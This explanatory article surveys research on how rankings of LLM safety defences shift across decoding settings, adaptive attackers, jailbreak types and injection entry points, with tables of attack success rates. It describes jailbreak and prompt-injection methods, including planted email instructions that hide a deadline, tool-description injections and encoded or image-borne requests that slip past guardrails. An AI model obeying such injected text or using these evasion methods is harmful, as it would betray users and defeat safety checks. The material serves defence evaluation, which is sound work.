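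### Latent adversarial training under a harsher decoder

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, replaced most of the repeated sampling with a search. For each harmful prompt, their program looks for a harmful answer that is, by default, at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length. It first draws ten ordinary answers and, if none qualifies, spends up to ten minutes exploring the tree of possible next tokens. The score is the share of 128 harmful prompts for which it finds such an answer.

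They used the program to test latent adversarial training, a kind of safety training in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to behave safely anyway. The search found no harmful answers under the model's default decoding, but it found them for 3 of 128 prompts (2.34%) under top-k sampling from the five most probable tokens.

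The search succeeded against an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on 24% of prompts under default decoding and on more than 90% under top-k sampling. Top-k is the harsher test because it keeps a fixed number of tokens, even when one is almost certain. If "Sorry" has a probability of 99%, top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps only "Sorry", but top-k sampling with $k=5$ also keeps four other tokens.

The model with latent adversarial training therefore did better under both decoders, so the order did not change, but the gap widened from 24 points to about 88 or more. Lin and colleagues did not run the same test on a rival defence, so we don't know whether latent adversarial training would stay ahead of one. A failed search is also weaker evidence if it ran out of time, as about 70% of the searches on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did.

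They ranked eight models both by this search and by plain sampling with the same number of tokens. Two of the 28 pairs of models changed order, both involving Llama 3.1 8B. Plain sampling broke Llama on 15 prompts and Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 18 each, while the search broke Llama on 31 and the two Qwen models on 27 and 21. The difference of three prompts out of 128 under plain sampling could easily be chance.

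The same paper also tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 with prompts from published jailbreaks, using a different jailbreak for each model. Greedy decoding gave 25% for Llama 3.1 and 13% for Qwen 3, while the search gave 39% and 47%. The order of the scores reverses, but because the jailbreaks differed, neither pair of scores can be used to rank the models.

### A defence that does nothing under greedy decoding

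Some users want the variety that comes with a high temperature, but high temperatures also weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for this case. The system starts a greedy answer and checks its opening words against a list of typical refusals. If the answer keeps matching, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples a new one at the temperature the user chose.

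If the user asks for greedy decoding, the defence changes nothing, because the user would have received the greedy answer anyway. A tester who used only greedy decoding would therefore rank the defence equal to having no defence.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from three public datasets, sampling ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). They measured how often each model still refused the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, the models maintained an average of 91.9% of refusals with ordinary sampling and 98.3% with refusal-gated decoding. The benefit was much smaller at lower temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak, the largest dataset, it was 0.5 percentage points at temperature 1.0 and 6.4 at 2.0.

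The gap is wider when the user can try ten times. At temperature 2.0, Gemma 4 E4B gave at least one coherent non-refusal on 38.2% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, but on only 5.9% with the gate.

The order of these two options should hold for any number of attempts. On each prompt, the gated system returns either a greedy refusal or an ordinary sample. Apart from rare errors by the gate, it is therefore no more likely than ordinary sampling to give a harmful answer on any prompt, so the two curves cannot cross. Resampling also doesn't help the attacker on prompts that the gate catches. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate missed about 20% of the greedy refusals, so even unlimited attempts could break only about that share. With Llama, the limit was about 2.5%.

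Rival defences have no such guarantee. Howard and colleagues also tested three that use a classifier to decide which prompts get a greedy answer: LlamaGuard-4, Shieldstral, and TPC, a probe that reads the model's internal activations. With ordinary sampling and refusal-gated decoding, that makes five methods, which gives ten pairs for each model and dataset, or 210 in all. Only 12 of the 210 pairs (about 6%) strictly reverse order between temperatures 1.0 and 2.0. In all 12, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other at both temperatures, and none involves ordinary sampling.

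The largest of these swaps are for Llama on WildJailbreak, where refusal-gated decoding moves from third to first:

| Refusals preserved | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | 99.62% | 99.13% | 97.99% |
| Shieldstral | 99.43% | 98.93% | 97.85% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 99.04% | 98.75% | 98.54% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 98.91% | 98.26% | 96.03% |
| Ordinary sampling | 98.50% | 97.46% | 92.11% |

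Variation between random seeds is too small to explain the lead at temperature 2.0. But these figures come from 795 prompts, so half a percentage point is about four prompts, and the old order might return with a different set of prompts.

The order reverses by a wider margin between ordinary sampling and SafeDecoding, which uses a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens of each answer. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding only on Llama. On the XSTest dataset, it preserved 98.2% of refusals at temperature 1.0, while ordinary sampling preserved 99.1%. At temperature 2.0, SafeDecoding preserved 98.0% and ordinary sampling 92.4%. SafeDecoding picks its two steered tokens without randomness, which probably explains why its score hardly changes.

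SafeDecoding scores clearly better than no defence at one temperature and worse at temperature 1.0, but the evidence that it is worse is weak. The deficit is less than two prompts out of 212, and about 20 of the 212 are harmless questions that sound dangerous. Answering one of these still counts as a lost refusal.

A method can preserve nearly all of a model's refusals and still fail to refuse many harmful requests. On WildJailbreak at temperature 2.0, SafeDecoding preserved 98.6% of refusals and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.5%. But SafeDecoding refused 93% of the harmful prompts and refusal-gated decoding only 76%, because the gate can only protect refusals that the model already makes. SafeDecoding also answered fewer of the harmless prompts, 71% compared with 92%.

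### Can a small test foresee a crossing?

To find a crossing beyond the budgets already tested, a tester needs a forecast. In the model that Feng and colleagues use, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, so a measured ASR at $n$ attempts gives a prediction for a larger budget $N$:

$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose A is safer than B at $n$ attempts but has the larger $\alpha$, so that its goals fall faster. Setting the two predictions equal gives the budget at which they cross:

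$$N^* = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR}_n^A}{1-\text{ASR}_n^B}\right)^{1/(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)}$$

Suppose A has an ASR of 20% at 100 attempts and B has 30%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, the curves cross at about 195 attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 for A and 0.15 for B, they cross at about 1,445. The forecast depends on the small difference between the two estimates of $\alpha$, so modest errors in either can move the crossing a long way or remove it.

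Feng and colleagues' published results allow a rough check on whether forecasts get orders right. They made their 1,000-attempt forecasts for three attacks on two models under two judges. This gives 18 pairs that share a judge and differ only in the attack or only in the model. Their forecasts put 16 pairs in the right order, and in the other two the true gap was about one point or less. The plug-in method got all 18 right, despite its much larger errors.

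This tests predictions of order but not of crossings, because the one crossing that Feng and colleagues describe had already happened by 15 attempts, and they based the forecast on 100 attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of different prompts grows. They estimate the chance that each prompt in a sample of 100 to 1,000 gets a harmful answer, fit a straight line to the ten most dangerous prompts on a transformed scale, and extend that line to as many as 90,000 prompts. In their main test, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

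They then used the forecasts to predict which of two models that write attack prompts would find the more dangerous prompt on the same budget, at a scale well beyond the sample. One model cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as the other, so the budget bought far fewer of its prompts. Choosing by forecast was correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Where the two true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

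Jones and colleagues were choosing between attackers, but forecasting which of two interventions will have the worse rare failures is much the same problem. With forecasts as accurate as theirs, a predicted change in rank is a reason to run the larger test before switching interventions.

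## Does the order change when the attacker gets stronger?

A stronger attacker can reverse the order of two defences, but more often it breaks nearly every defence, leaving little to rank. The clearest reversals come from a different kind of attack rather than a stronger one. Two defences can rank in the opposite order on two fixed sets of jailbreaks, even with the same model, judge and number of attempts.

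### Attacks the defence has already seen

A static attack is a fixed set of prompts, usually ones that worked on an earlier model. Developers often train a model to refuse these prompts, or a filter to recognise them, and then report how few still succeed. This result measures how the defence handles those prompts and similar ones. A rival defence built without them will tend to score worse, even if both defences are equally weak against a new prompt.

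MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents. A standard template for planted instructions succeeded 35% of the time against the ordinary Llama and 5% against MetaSecAlign. When the attacker could revise the instructions after seeing what the agent did, the rates were 100% and 96%. MetaSecAlign was safer in both tests, but the difference in attack success shrank from 30 percentage points to 4.

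The second test is adaptive. The attacker, a person or a program, tries inputs, sees how the defended system responds, and bases new inputs on the most promising ones. In harder versions, the attacker also gets a description of the defence or sees a filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attacker, including search programs, models that learned from their own successes, and more than 500 human contestants. They broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

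Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recount that training a classifier on a fixed set of subtly altered images did not protect it from attackers who tailored new alterations to that classifier. Training gave meaningful protection only when it generated fresh attacks at every step, and then only against the kinds of attack it included.

### Seven defences under a template and a search

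Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their results across all 12 defences, because they mostly tested each one the way its original paper did. But they tested seven of the defences on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to emphasise what the user asked for. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls, which would suggest that planted instructions caused them.

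The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, template | Llama 3.3 70B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
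| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |

Seven defences make 21 pairs on each model. Switching from the template to the search reverses the order of 3 pairs on Gemini, 9 on Llama and 6 on MetaSecAlign, which the team also combined with each defence. That is 18 of 63 pairs, or 29%, and another 9 pairs tie under one of the two attacks. On the fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, even with no defence, so it could not be used to rank the defences. The search had success rates from 47% to 81% on that model.

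Most of the 18 reversals could be noise, since one scenario is worth 1.25 points. Only one of the reversed pairs differs by at least 10 points under both attacks. On Llama, MELON beats Model Armor by 10 points against the template attack and loses to it by 13 against the search attack.

First place changes less between the template and the search. PIGuard comes first on all three models under the search. Under the template, it comes first on Llama and ties with MELON on the other two models. A developer who relied on the template would have chosen PIGuard or had to break a tie between PIGuard and MELON.

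### An order among broken defences

The search succeeded against PIGuard in 61–71% of scenarios on those three models, and against the other six defences in 82–100%. Anyone deciding whether an agent can safely read untrusted email would reject all seven, but if they had to deploy the agent anyway, they would still want PIGuard because it stops about a third of the attacks.

But Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their advantage after being tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

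A defence can also make attacks take more queries without preventing them. On Gemini, the search found a successful attack after a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the difference. But 46 queries will do little to deter someone who has automated the attack.

With a strong enough attacker, even PIGuard's lead disappears. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one contestant succeeded in all 29. If defences are scored by whether any attacker succeeded, they all tie at a 100% attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because those defences would block the attack by design in most of these scenarios.

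### Unequal effort

The attacker in an adaptive test may work harder against one defence than another, and the order may then reflect that effort. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. Their one large reversal, between MELON and Model Armor on Llama, illustrates the problem. The table's 95% for MELON matches the result for an attacker with full knowledge of MELON. A search with no information about MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time, which would leave MELON ahead of Model Armor, where attacks succeeded 82% of the time, as it was under the template. Against Model Armor, the attacker instead saw the filter's verdict on each attempt.

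Human effort is even harder to equalise. With the PromptGuard filter protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of contestants' submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without a defence. On five of the six models, the success rate was higher with the filter than without it. The contest gave more points for shorter prompts, so anyone who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. Those submissions raised the success rate, so the filter itself probably did not help the attackers.

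Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. One reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is not robust, however long it took to find. This makes the scores useful for deciding whether to trust a defence, but it does not justify ranking defences by them, because an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on how often a defence can fail. If attacks succeed 95% of the time against one defence and 60% against another, an untried attack may succeed just as often against the second as the first.

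A ranking is fairer when every defence faces the same attack program, with the same number of queries and the same amount of inside knowledge. The pressure may still be unequal, because a search method may happen to suit one defence better than another. A fixed list of attacks avoids tailored effort, but whoever chooses the list can influence the ranking. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, chose attacks by their success against undefended models, because a list chosen to beat particular defences could look cherry-picked. They acknowledge that their method may miss attacks that exploit a weakness in one defence.

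### A different attack, a different winner

Luo and Han began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, and gave attacks of the same type the same number of attempts. They then tested the defences against five representative attacks. Some defences checked the user's prompt and others checked the model's answer. These are some of the attack success rates for Vicuna, over 100 harmful goals:

| Defence | Adaptive | DSN | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
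|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (prompt) | 100% | 1% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard (prompt) | 0% | 60% | 57% | 94% |
| Llama Guard (answer) | 6% | 13% | 97% | 39% |
| WildGuard (answer) | 24% | 14% | 65% | 38% |

In this test, the Adaptive attack is a fixed template with a fixed suffix. DSN also adds a machine-generated suffix. The perplexity filter measures how unlikely a text is, so it catches DSN's odd strings but misses Adaptive entirely. Prompt Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained to recognise malicious prompts, blocks Adaptive every time but misses DSN on most goals. The filter therefore beats Prompt Guard by 59 points against DSN and loses to it by 100 points against Adaptive, differences far too large to be noise.

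Defenses with the same average can rank differently against different attacks. Two combinations of filters, one checking prompts and the other checking answers, both reduce attack success by an average of 86.7%. On Vicuna, the prompt filters let through 9% of SequentialBreak attacks, which embed the request in a longer sequence, and 43% of ReNeLLM attacks, which use another model to rewrite the request. The answer filters let through 53% and 4%, respectively. In a test of just these two attacks, the prompt filters would rank first if SequentialBreak made up more than 47% of the test, and the answer filters would rank first if it made up less.

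A developer can use both combinations. When Luo and Han ran them in sequence and added a reminder to behave safely to the prompt, no attack succeeded on more than 7% of goals, but the model's score for response quality fell by 14.3%. An extra filter can only block more, so it should not make any attack easier, but changing the prompt might. When they added the reminder to a pair of answer filters, the success rate of the template attack on Vicuna rose from 4% to 10%.

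Luo and Han recommend three combinations, one each for users who care most about security, usefulness or memory. Their safety order, averaged over the five attacks, stayed the same on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the top two were only 0.2 points apart on Gemini.

### When the best defence depends on the model

Several well-known defences target machine-generated suffixes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such defences against 100 jailbreaks in fluent language, such as role-plays and invented scenarios. Four of the six models refused every prompt with no defence at all, so the useful comparison comes from the other two:

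| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% |

Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks what remains. Semantic Smoothing paraphrases the prompt, Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some words and asks the model to fill them in, and SmoothLLM swaps random characters. The last three do this to several copies of the prompt and take a majority vote. (The table omits a perplexity filter because the paper gives conflicting accounts of its result on Phi-4.)

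Three of the six pairs of defences change order between the two models, which is the number expected if the rankings were unrelated. In the clearest case, Erase-and-Check is 16 points safer than Self-Denoised Smoothing on Phi-4 but 15 points less safe on Granite. With 100 prompts, differences that large would be unusual by chance.

A defence that works against one attack can be worse than no defence against another. SmoothLLM's developers reported that it cut the success rate of GCG's suffixes to below 1%. Against the fluent prompts, it raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues found rates above the undefended baseline in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. In a single comparison, an increase like the one on Phi-4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but it is the largest of 30, so it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

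The models ranked in nearly the same order whichever defence they used, until Pratap and colleagues spread the attack over four turns of conversation. DeepSeek-R1 32B had refused every single-turn prompt without a defence, but the four-turn attack succeeded in 75.7% of its conversations. It therefore ranked below Phi-4 (56.1%) and Granite (59.9%).

### A winner that trained on the same attacks

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) has the widest of these comparisons, covering 33 open models and 22 attacks. It presents a defence that inserts punctuation into the prompt to disrupt jailbreaks while leaving ordinary questions readable. The paper compares this defence with Llama Guard, with RA-LLM, which randomly drops pieces of the prompt, and with Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety first. A judge rated answers from 0 to 10. Each defence's score was the drop in harmfulness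 on malicious prompts plus the change in helpfulness on ordinary questions, which was usually a loss.

The best defence depended on the attack here too, although AlcaTRAz had the best score in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack. RA-LLM had the best score in 23.5%, Goal Prioritization in 3.0% and Llama Guard in 0.1%. RA-LLM did better than AlcaTRAz on four attack types, including one that searches for an effective suffix.

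Reš and colleagues developed the winner, AlcaTRAz, using the same 22 attack methods and the same judge that they later used in the test. Although the test prompts were new, this overlap gives AlcaTRAz the usual advantage of a static test. They did not test it against an attacker who knows the punctuation rule, and they do not claim it is robust against one.

Llama Guard's last place also depends on the scoring and the set-up. It had by far the lowest average harmfulness, 1.30 against 4.48 for AlcaTRAz, but scored only 1.10 for helpfulness on ordinary questions, against AlcaTRAz's 8.35. If helpfulness counted less than about 44% as much as safety, Llama Guard would have a better average score than AlcaTRAz. Reš and colleagues note that its low helpfulness may come from the thresholds and implementation they used. That seems likely, because Luo and Han found that Llama Guard reduced response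 quality by only 4.1% when it checked answers.

### Three Anthropic models under different attacks

Comparing whole models can show whether a stronger attack changes their ranking, though it cannot isolate the effect of a safety intervention. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

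| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 is safest under every attack. Opus 4.8 is safer than Fable 5.1 in both tests they share, but in the tree search they differ by only 18 successful attacks out of 7,826 attempts on each. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have made it look worse.

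Much of Fable 5's lead under the tree search comes from how often the model returned no answer. Among attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded 9.74% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.13% against Opus 4.8. Under the persuasive rewrite, the gap remained large, at 0.69% for Fable 5 and 3.07% for Opus 4.8.

The order does reverse by topic. When results from the persuasive rewrites and the tree search are pooled, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On criminal and economic requests, they succeeded about 8.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 13.5% against Fable 5.1. A company worried mainly about malware and one worried mainly about fraud would therefore rank these two models differently.

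### Can the curves of two targets cross?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of attacker strength more directly in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them write jailbreaks against 29 targets. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often on average, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores would predict.

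An average over targets can't show whether two of them change places. But Panfilov and colleagues also fit a separate curve for each target, and the form of that curve shows when a crossing would occur. If $m$ is the attacker's exam score, the curve for a given target is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = a + b\,\log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The slope $b$ measures how quickly the target weakens as attackers improve. The lines for two targets cross somewhere unless their slopes are equal. The target with the steeper line is safer against attackers below the crossing and less safe against those above it.

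For two invented targets, let A have $a=-2.20$ and $b=2$, and let B have $a=-1.39$ and $b=1$:

| Attacker's exam score | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | A |
| 62% | 23% | 29% | A |
| 69% | 36% | 36% | Tie |
| 88% | 86% | 65% | B |

The strongest attacker that Panfilov and colleagues used scored about 62%. A tester who used only that attacker would rank A first, and would need results from weaker attackers to see that A's lead was shrinking. The same calculation applies to two defences on one model. A real crossing matters only if it falls within the range of attacker strength the system will face, which rises as open models improve.

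## Does the order change with where the attack enters and what the defence can see?

Two systems can swap ranks when the same hostile text reaches them by a different route. In the largest controlled test, moving the text from one part of a tool to another reversed the order of almost half the pairs of models. Tests of defences contain fewer reversals, and in most of those reversals the two defences were nearly tied under at least one condition.

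### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Agents read emails, files and web pages that strangers can write. This text reaches the model alongside the user's request, and the model can mistake some of it for an instruction. An attack that exploits this mistake is called an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model follows them, the user misses the deadline and sees nothing wrong.

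Someone who sends an email controls part of a tool's output, while someone who publishes or tampers with a tool can also control its description.

### The same text in two places

Sakib and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by keeping everything else fixed. They gave each agent an attacker-controlled tool and added identical text to either the tool's output or its description. The text claimed that the tool would silently produce corrupted results unless the agent first completed another step, which was the attacker's goal. They ran 13 models at temperature zero on AgentDojo's four task suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace), for 6,830 attempts in total.

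The table gives average attack success rates over the four suites for six of the models:

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash drops from second safest of the 13 models to last, while GPT-4.1 rises from twelfth to third. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) change order, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. That interval includes 50%, the rate expected for two unrelated rankings. A different resampling method in the paper's appendix gives a wider interval of 33.3% to 57.7%. The rate varies by suite, from 38.5% in travel to 57.7% in workspace.

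Some of the 35 reversals are between models with close scores, but in 18 of them the two models' scores differ by at least 10 points in both conditions. A regression over all the attempts also shows that the effect of the entry point differs between models by far more than chance would explain. But Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-4.1 is in 19 of the 35 reversed pairs, and among the other 11 models only 16 of 55 pairs (29%) change order.

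An attacker who can plant text in either tool outputs or descriptions will use whichever works better. Sakib and colleagues therefore compared the ranking for tool outputs with a ranking by each model's worse surface, and 15 of 78 pairs of models (19.2%) changed order. Eleven of the 15 involve Gemini-3-Flash, so testing tool outputs alone would have put the other 12 models in nearly the same order. But a developer who picked a model from the top of that list would have been misled about its safety, because the only two models with attack success rates below 10% on tool outputs, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, were both well above 10% on descriptions.

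A tester can often find a model's weaker surface with little testing. The surface that was weaker on three suites was also weaker on the fourth in 76.9% of cases. Trying five tasks on both surfaces, then testing only the one that looked weaker, recovered about 73% of the risk that testing tool outputs alone would have missed. Choosing the surface based only on other developers' models did worse than always testing tool outputs.

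Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment outside AgentDojo with four models and four simple scenarios, and all six pairs of models changed order. Llama-3.3-70B was more vulnerable through descriptions (75%) than through outputs (25%), the opposite of its result in AgentDojo. With so few scenarios this may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume that a model is always weaker on the same surface.

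The experiment covers only two surfaces and one family of attack text. The text reads like a note in a tool's documentation, so it may be more convincing in a description than other attacks would be. Removing single parts of it, such as its urgent tone or its justification, did not make it less effective there. Sakib and colleagues did not repeat the whole comparison with a differently written attack, so we don't know how many of the 35 reversals would remain.

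### Defences on tool outputs and tool descriptions

The reversals so far are between models. For defences, Sakib and colleagues ran a smaller test with three models on the banking suite:

| Setting | Attack success, tool output | Attack success, tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
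| Mark tool output with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

The tool filter comes first in both columns. It inspects tool descriptions and withholds some of them from the model. A model that never sees a tool won't call it, which probably explains why the filter also stopped the attacks in tool outputs. The other three settings reverse order from the first column to the second, and both prompt-based defences go from better than no defence to worse.

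Those gaps are small. The percentages are based on about 144 attempts per setting for outputs and 141 for descriptions. On descriptions, repeating the request did worse than no defence by about five attempts, and delimiters did worse by about four. Even if those five were the only attempts whose result changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and more often if other results had changed in both directions. On outputs, delimiters beat no defence by a single attempt. Repeating the request did better by 11, which has a fair chance of being a real improvement. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion than a reversal: repeating the request may help with attacks in tool outputs, and neither prompt-based defence visibly helps with attacks in descriptions.

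Whether the filter ranks first also depends on how much usefulness the developer can give up. With the filter, the agents completed only 27.1% of their ordinary tasks. A developer who needed at least half of those tasks to succeed would have to rule out the filter and choose among the three settings whose test results were barely distinguishable.

Delimiters did much better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. The attacker plants text in places such as files, file names and terminal output. On a set of tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded, delimiters lowered the average success rate over five models from 58.2% to 25.7%, and the rate fell for every model. In this version, each marked passage came with a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data, which may explain part of the difference. Telling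 the model at the start to follow only the user's request, and reminding it after everything it read, lowered the rate further, to 14.3%. Two guard models that screened the same text left the rate at about 44%.

Four of the five models were tested on fewer tasks with the prompt-based defences than with the guard models, so small differences between the two kinds of defence would be unreliable. A gap of 18 points or more is harder to dismiss. But none of the attacks came through a tool description, so the result doesn't show that the better defences would also do better against attacks that did.

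Agents also have entry points that neither benchmark isolates. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) covers attacks on an agent's long-term memory. Hostile text stored in memory returns in later sessions as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that models are trained to trust. A defence that checks tool outputs will therefore miss it. *Skill-Inject* (2026) tests skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. A defence that treats any instruction in outside text as suspicious is no use here, because skill files are supposed to contain instructions.

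Changing the setting doesn't always change the order much. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Most models were weakest in tool use, so the change of setting was closer to shifting their success rates together than to reordering them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were exceptions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time in computer use and 0.6% in tool use, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% and 8.9% of the time. The tasks also differed between settings, so this comparison is looser than one that moves the same text between two places.

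### How much of the refusing does the guardrail do?

A guardrail is a filter that checks text and can block it before it reaches the model. When a system with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail or the model may have stopped it, and a single attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, recorded what stopped each attack on a team of cooperating agents. With GPT-5 running on Microsoft's Azure service, none of 90 attacks through tools and memory succeeded. Azure's own filter stopped 54 of them and the model handled the other 36. Llama 3.1 8B had no such filter, and the model handled all 90. When Hossain and colleagues added their own filter to the Llama system, it blocked all 90, but it made the system no safer against those attacks because the success rate was already zero. A developer who compared several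 filters on this test would have found them all tied.

The same filter did help when the attack was in the user's message, cutting its success rate on Llama from 77% to 10%. But attacks reworded to avoid known phrases succeeded 57% of the time with or without the filter.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much of the refusing one guardrail did under different conditions. WildGuard is a classifier that reads only text. It replaces any prompt it blocks with a fixed refusal, so a tester can count its blocks exactly and attribute the remaining refusals to the model. Zhang and colleagues placed it in front of two open models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition:

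| What WildGuard read | Prompts it blocked | Its share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | 99% |

The attacker controls the first two conditions. In the first, the requests were in plain words but sent as pictures of text, and WildGuard never received the pictures. WildGuard had blocked all 100 of the same requests when they were sent as ordinary text.

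Whether an attack arrives as text or as an image can change which guardrail looks best. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both, blocked 99% of the prompts sent to InternVL3 in either form. With Pixtral behind the guardrail, text attacks succeeded 0% of the time with WildGuard and 1% with GuardReasoner-VL, a difference of one prompt. When the requests came as images, the rates were 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A tester who used only text would have called the two guardrails equal and perhaps chosen the cheaper one.

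When the guardrails were placed in front of InternVL3, the same image attacks succeeded only 7% of the time with WildGuard and 0% with GuardReasoner-VL, because InternVL3 refused most of the requests itself. Tests are less able to distinguish between guardrails when the model behind them refuses more requests on its own. The difference between the guardrails may reappear when the developer changes the model.

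### When the test shows the defence the hidden request

In the last condition in the WildGuard table, the tester gives the defence the attacker's request as it was before encoding. Attackers encode a request so that filters won't recognise it, for example by storing its words in reverse order in a Python program and asking the model to complete the program. The tester can supply the original request because the benchmark contains both versions, but a defence in use would receive only the encoded prompt.

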